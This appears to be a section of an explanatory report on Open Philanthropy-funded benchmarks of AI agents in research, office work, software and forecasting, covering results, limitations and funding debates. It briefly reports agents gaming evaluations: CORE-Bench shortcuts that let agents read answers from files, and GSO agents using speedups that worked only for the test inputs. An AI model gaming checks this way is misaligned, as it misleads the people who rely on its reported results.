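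On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% with CORE-Agent and 42.2% with Claude Code, so Claude Code was not the better scaffold for every model. The team suspected that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with its own product, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models were holding stronger ones back. Either way, the earlier scores had badly understated what some models could do. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 scored 26.7% with CORE-Agent. On the corrected version of the benchmark, the same model at the same setting scored 84.6% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. A government relying on the first figure would have concluded that GPT-5 could rarely reproduce a paper.

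In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the records of the agents' work and found 20 tasks with shortcuts that let an agent read the answer from a file already in the folder, without running anything. They also found 15 tasks with other errors, such as wrong reference answers. Version 1.1, with 39 tasks, corrects both problems, and the best agents still score between 97% and 100%. On 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, scores ranged from 84% to 100%. Shortcuts and the original choice of subjects therefore do not fully explain the high scores.

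*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) raises a stronger objection, that CORE-Bench draws only on CodeOcean, where projects are already known to run. Siegel's team at Princeton chose this source deliberately, to measure whether agents can run code rather than whether the papers are right. But someone who checks a paper before publication doesn't know whether its results will reproduce. An agent that always finds a way to produce a number might be a poor judge of that, and CORE-Bench cannot reveal the problem. The team also excluded code that takes more than 45 minutes to run.

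Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment under somewhat more realistic conditions. Five of the authors tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, some of which might not be reproducible, in 50 sessions of up to three hours, 25 with GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. The sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long. The real difference is probably larger, because five of them hit the time limit and none of the sessions with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did all the work after a person started it. However, the participants knew when they had AI help and were testing their own hypothesis, and the team didn't check whether the reproduced results were correct.

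Open Philanthropy's grant to Narayanan was for a benchmark of AI research and development, and its description does not mention CORE-Bench. Siegel and colleagues do not list Open Philanthropy among their supporters, but Nadgir and colleagues thank Coefficient Giving. The grant may therefore have paid for the later work by Nadgir and colleagues rather than the original benchmark.

### Research ideas: two experiments at Stanford

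Tatsunori Hashimoto's team at Stanford studied how well AI can choose what to research, a task that requires more originality than rerunning old code. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas from an AI agent with ideas from researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as safety, coding and mathematics.

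Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. The agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. An LLM then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style, so that reviewers could not recognise the source by its tone. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from AI. Twenty-four of them had also written ideas, so 104 people took part.

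On a scale from 1 to 10, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant in three tests, which treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but this could easily be chance. When one author chose the best AI ideas by hand, the chosen ideas averaged 5.81 for novelty.

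Thirty-seven of the 49 researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the agent was not compared with their best work. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the agent generated were distinct. Reviewers agreed with each other only 56% of the time in a test where guessing would give 50%. Their overall scores closely followed how exciting an idea seemed and had almost no relation to how feasible it seemed.

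Si and colleagues had planned from the start to find out what happens when people carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea on a topic of their choice, without revealing its source. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Fifty-eight reviewers then judged the results blind. The table compares the average scores of the same 43 ideas before and after the work:

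| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. The second study weakens the first by showing that the first measured how promising an idea looks on paper. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that their score depended on it. Those who reviewed the finished projects could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and flawed measurements that few proposal reviewers had mentioned.

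Six of the AI ideas had called for large studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic scoring. The AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas when Si and colleagues left those six out, so this change alone does not explain the result. Chance may explain a little of the drop. Before the experiments, these 24 AI ideas had an average effectiveness score of 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for the AI ideas in the first study, so they were likely to fall somewhat on a second assessment. But that difference of about 0.5 points is far smaller than the observed fall of 1.9 points.

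In the second study, the difference between the two declines in score is statistically significant, but the difference between the final scores is not when each idea counts once, so the study does not show that human ideas are better. Both studies also tested a model from mid-2024 on a narrow kind of research, and repeating them for every new model would be impractical. Pay for the second study alone came to roughly $120,000 at the stated rates, and its method is too slow to keep up with the technology. Having experts read proposals is cheaper but was less valid here, since it gave the wrong impression.

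Si and colleagues list gifts from Open Philanthropy among the second study's funding sources. Later researchers have looked for cheaper measures. For instance, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall mix of AI ideas with the mix in published papers. This comparison may reveal repetitiveness, but not whether an idea works.

### Three other projects

Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, who led the Boston University project, are among the creators of RExBench, which tests work that falls between replication and original research. An agent receives a published AI paper with its code and has to implement an extension described by an expert. According to the survey in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), RExBench has 12 extensions, each worth about eight percentage points of the score. Because the expert supplies the idea, a program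 can check the agent's results without the reviewers that the Stanford team needed.

The Center for Open Science, which organises large projects to repeat published studies, leads a two-year project with Pennsylvania State University, the University of Notre Dame and Old Dominion University. Its main question is whether an LLM can read a paper and predict whether the findings would hold up in an independent test (Wu, *Benchmark*, 2024). The researchers can compare the predictions with the results of hundreds of earlier attempts to repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences. They distinguish reproduction (the same data and analysis), which CORE-Bench covers, from replication (the same question with new data). Many of the earlier results are public, so a model's prediction that a famous study would fail may come from memorised results instead of an assessment of the paper. *ReplicatorBench*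 (Nguyen, Obadage et al., 2026), by researchers from all four institutions, is a benchmark for agents that replicate social and behavioural research.

Matthew Kenney's work is the one clear case in which support for an individual grew into a grant to an organisation, the Algorithmic Research Group. Both grants funded tests of whether agents can speed up AI research, and Open Philanthropy describes the second as following the first. Kenney's *ML Research Benchmark* tested two agents on a range of AI research challenges in October 2024. The agents produced working baselines, the standard solutions that researchers set out to beat, for many tasks, but did not carry out non-trivial research or model development.

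## Benchmarks of office work, software and forecasting

The seven grants outside hacking and research, worth $3.1 million in total, paid for tests of office work, programming, data science, legal work, moneymaking and forecasting.

### Office work: TheAgentCompany

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024), a benchmark from Graham Neubig's team at Carnegie Mellon, acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy. The team took its subtitle, "Benchmarking LLM Agents on Consequential Real World Tasks", from the title of the call. Open Philanthropy had asked for a test of the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants.

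To find economically important jobs, the team used O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They multiplied the number of people in each occupation by the median salary and left out jobs that involve a lot of physical labour, such as nursing. The remaining jobs included software developers, general managers and financial managers. The team built an imaginary software company because such a company employs all of them.

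The company has four internal websites, for code, documents, project management and chat. An agent works with a browser, a code editor and a terminal, as an employee would. Some tasks leave out necessary information, so the agent has to ask a colleague for it in the chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities.

The 175 tasks include 69 in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science and 12 in finance. In one finance task, the agent fills in part of a US tax form from the company's records and asks the finance director about two ambiguous questions. Twenty students, engineers and managers spent about 3,000 hours creating the tasks.

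Each task has several checkpoints worth a number of points. The score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0).

Xu and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a "sprint", a short period of planned work on a software project:

| Checkpoint | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished work to the next sprint | 2 of 2 | Done |
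| Notify the people responsible | 1 of 1 | Done |
| Download the code and measure how much of it the tests cover | 1 of 2 | Downloaded, but not measured |
| Write and share a summary report | 0 of 2 | Not done |
| Revise the report after the manager's feedback | 0 of 1 | Not done |

The agent earned four of eight points but did not finish the task, so it scored 0.5 × 4/8, or 25%. Even with seven points, it would have scored only 44%. The formula gives the continuous scale that Open Philanthropy wanted, with a large jump when the agent completes the task.

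When the benchmark launched in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led, completing 24% of the tasks. In the revised paper of May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% and scored 39.3% with partial credit, at about $4 per task. No newer scores are known, and these are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

The agents did better at software engineering than at administration, finance and data science, although most people would find much of the administrative work easier. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers have concentrated on coding because it has well-known benchmarks and plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative records private. Many failures also showed a lack of common sense about office work. One agent could not find the right person in the chat, so it gave another user that person's name. Another asked a colleague whom to meet next, got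 a name, and stopped without contacting that person.

### Realism and the press

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they thought up most of the tasks themselves, from experience in similar jobs, and chose fairly straightforward ones that a program could grade. They also had no money to test human professionals. This last limit matters most, because some tasks contain deliberate traps that catch people too. Without human scores, nobody can say how far an agent with 30% falls below a competent employee.

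When the benchmark launched, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best agent, played the simulated colleagues, and helped to grade 51 of the tasks. The team used it as a grader mainly for simple checks, and found only one faulty conversation in the 41 tasks with simulated colleagues. That makes large errors unlikely, but it does not rule out a small advantage for Claude. Other researchers have judged the benchmark more realistic than its rivals. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which tests agents with a much larger set of tools, builds on it for that reason.

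Journalists used the results mainly to reassure workers. Futurism's *Hiring Squad* called them "laughably chaotic" and said AI was not coming for readers' careers any time soon. Tech.co's *A Fake Company Staffed Only With AI Agents Was a Total Disaster* reported the 24% success rate, and Futurism's *Agents Washed* gave Gemini's later result as a 70% failure rate. Xu and colleagues had warned against drawing conclusions about whole jobs, because their tasks do not cover all the work of any occupation.

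Some coverage was also out of date. In January 2026 TechCentral.ie still presented Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best agent, eight months after the team published a better result. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would give early warning of fast progress, but if nobody keeps running a benchmark, its old scores can continue to circulate as news and hide that progress.

### Software: SWE-bench Multimodal and GSO

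Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton was already known for SWE-bench, the most popular test of software engineering agents. The grant did not fund SWE-bench, which appeared in October 2023, before the call opened. Open Philanthropy gave the group $1,045,620 for a benchmark in the same field, which was probably *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), a successor released five months after the award. The paper acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy but does not name the call.

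Both benchmarks use real bug reports from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An agent receives a report and the project's code, and must change the code so that failing tests pass without breaking the others. SWE-bench covers only Python projects, and few of its reports contain images. The new benchmark has 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects, such as tools for maps, charts and web pages, and every task includes an image or video. The team estimated that 44% of the tasks would take a developer more than an hour, but only 6% more than four hours. Most therefore fall short of the "few hours or more" that Open Philanthropy set as the threshold for its hardest tasks.

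The best systems solved 12.2% of the tasks in October 2024, when the record on a popular subset of SWE-bench was 43%. Images explain only part of the difference. When the team removed them in a smaller trial, one agent's success rate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 16% to 13%. A bigger problem was that high scores on SWE-bench had partly reflected tools built to fit it. Several leading scaffolds worked only with Python, and one of them, Agentless, solved nothing in early trials until the team spent 15 hours writing a new component for it.

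Koushik Sen's team at Berkeley received $739,866 to build a benchmark with R2E, its method for turning a GitHub project into an environment where agents can run and test code. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) credits "the R2E OpenPhilanthropy grant". GSO tests how well agents can make software faster. Each of its 102 tasks comes from an improvement that an expert made to a widely used program, and these improvements changed 108 lines on average. The agent receives the older code and a speed test, and succeeds if its version still works correctly and reaches at least 95% of the expert's performance.

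A task has several speed tests, so the team had to combine the results in a way that agents could not exploit. Suppose a change makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of the two speedups (1,000 and 0.1) is 10, which looks like a large improvement. Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is about 0.2 and indicates a slowdown.

In May 2025 no model succeeded on more than 5% of the tasks in one attempt. Claude 4 wrote working code in about 70% of cases, but the code was rarely fast enough. Agents often chose easy tricks, such as a shortcut that worked only for the inputs in the speed test. With ten attempts, o4-mini solved 21% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4% of those that also needed lower-level languages. It beat the expert at least once, by rewriting an image reader so that it no longer unpacked every frame.

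Speed has no upper limit, so GSO suits the call's preference for open-ended measures better than most of the funded benchmarks. Its main score is pass or fail, but the team also reports results at thresholds below 95%, which can show progress earlier.

### Should a funder pay people who build agents?

In July 2024 a critic objected to the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants because both professors were also building agents. Narasimhan had described his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience and language. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, which makes an open-source programming agent called OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands. The critic feared that money for measuring AI would help advance it. One commenter replied that a funder can easily check whether it got a good benchmark, which makes it harder for grantees to divert the money. But the commenter admitted that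 benchmarks can speed up research by giving developers a target.

Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy had addressed this in a webinar when the calls opened. He said that benchmark makers often need a good agent to show what existing models can do, but that most of the effort should go into measurement. The webinar's slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, added that some teams could reduce the risk by keeping their benchmarks private.

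The foundation had also asked others for their opinion. For Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023), Ajeya Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Cotra wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse", in which one overly optimistic actor goes ahead with something that most informed people would have stopped. The email stated openly that the work would probably bring superhuman AI sooner. Thirty people replied:

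| Overall view of the calls | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

The result shows that Open Philanthropy was not acting against its own field's wishes, although Cotra chose whom to ask and a third of them did not answer. It is weaker evidence on the later objection, because the respondents judged a draft of the calls before anyone knew who would receive the money, and some attached conditions. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but said the answer depended on how much research on advanced agents the calls would pay for. Habryka would have opposed a $5 million training run, but thought runs below about $1 million were probably good. Nate Soares had no idea whether the calls would help, and worried that evaluations would create a false sense of security.

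The teams' releases give the critic little support on the two grants in question. Xu and colleagues tested existing agents and did not present a better one. Their main scaffold was OpenHands, which gave Neubig's company some publicity, especially since OpenHands scored 8.6% with GPT-4o and the only rival they tested scored 4.0%. The Princeton team added a browser and screenshots to its own scaffold, SWE-agent, but the best score stayed at 12.2%. Nadeau had allowed for this kind of work.

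The Berkeley grant, which the critic did not mention, is a better example of the problem. *R2E-Gym* (2025) is a large collection of practice environments for training programming agents, with a method for choosing the best of several attempts. It raised agents built on openly available models to 51%, then a record for such models, on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The team acknowledges the same Open Philanthropy grant. The project was meant to improve agents, which the call had excluded, so Open Philanthropy's assurance did not fully hold. The harm was probably small, since the work brought open models level with only some commercial ones and the whole grant was below Habryka's limit.

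The benchmarks have also become tools for developers, as the commenter expected. In January 2026 Neubig's company launched a public ranking of models for programming agents, and OpenHands uses SWE-bench Multimodal as its test of web development. Customers and the public can learn from such a ranking, but developers can also try to raise their scores on it.

### Data science, law and moneymaking

Three other grants have no known published benchmark. The largest, a two-year grant to the Cambridge team, funds a test of agents on data science tasks, according to Open Philanthropy. Dongyeop Kang's project at the University of Minnesota concerns how well models can automate legal tasks.

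Harmony Intelligence received its grant for a benchmark that tests whether agents can make money on their own. Good Ventures says the benchmark was to be publicly available, so its absence is more notable than an internal tool's would be. A result on law or moneymaking would have been more informative about the wider economy than another programming test.

### Forecasting: ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, received $100,000 to develop a forecasting benchmark with Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper with authors from both institutions, describes such a benchmark.

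ForecastBench asks only about events that have not happened when a system submits its forecasts, so the answers cannot be in its training data. Earlier forecasting tests used past events that occurred after a model's training data ended. Those tests expire when developers train newer models, and a model may have learned about events after that date during the final stages of training.

Every two weeks the Institute releases 1,000 questions, and AI teams have 24 hours to answer. "Market" questions come from websites where people bet on or predict events, such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A program generates "dataset" questions, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, from regularly updated statistics. Half of the 1,000 questions combine two others to test whether a system understands how events are related.

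The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Since March 2026 the Institute has converted the result to a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). On this scale a perfect forecaster scores 100% and someone who always answers 50% scores 50%. The Institute also adjusts for question difficulty, because not everyone answers the same questions.

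Market questions can take years to resolve. Until then, the Institute scores a forecast by its distance from the crowd's latest prediction on the website. This gives early results, but it also rewards a system for staying close to the crowd.

In 2024 the models were compared with superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The superforecasters clearly beat every model, and the best models did about as well as the public. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. The public had fallen from second place to 22nd.

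The gap had nearly closed by July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions. These often require judgement about unusual events, so a lead on them is more impressive than a lead on questions about statistics.

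However, the human side of the comparison is weak. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those AI systems answer now, and the adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time. *The copier line* (2026) notes that the superforecasters' overall score gives the set of 57 market questions the same weight as the set of 521 dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as each dataset question. With so few market questions, failing to find a difference is only modest evidence that there is none.

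Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that some systems may pass the human mark by luck, because the Institute tests many of them every two weeks, and argues that AI benefits from easy access to data on many questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Institute itself acknowledges much of this criticism and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The best AI systems are probably now close to expert forecasters on these questions, and perhaps level with them.

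### The expert panel and the rest of the impacts call

The same institute received the largest known grant under the smaller impacts call, for the panel of expert forecasters. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* puts the amount at $1,071,000 over two years. This grant and the $174,112 for the University of Ottawa account for about $1.25 million of the call's $2 million. The recipients of the remaining $750,000 or so are unknown.

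The panel is almost certainly the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), although the grant's description does not use that name. LEAP began in the summer of 2025 and is due to run for three years. It regularly surveys more than 300 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of its questions have answers that can be checked later. The panel repeats some of them, so it can show how opinions change. In June 2026, for instance, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) returned to a question from the first round.

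*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts expected AI to have major effects by 2040, but far smaller ones than the leaders of AI companies predicted. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The disagreement that had led Open Philanthropy to open the calls therefore remained two years later.

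Surveys like LEAP are easy to misinterpret. One question described several scenarios for AI progress and asked panellists to predict how many of the others would later choose each one. The Institute first reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that someone who is 60% sure a scenario will happen may expect nearly everyone to choose it if it does. The Institute revised its report. A commenter also said that even the baseline scenario might assume faster progress than the panellists expected. The correction does not affect the forecasts of concrete events, such as the one about mathematics.
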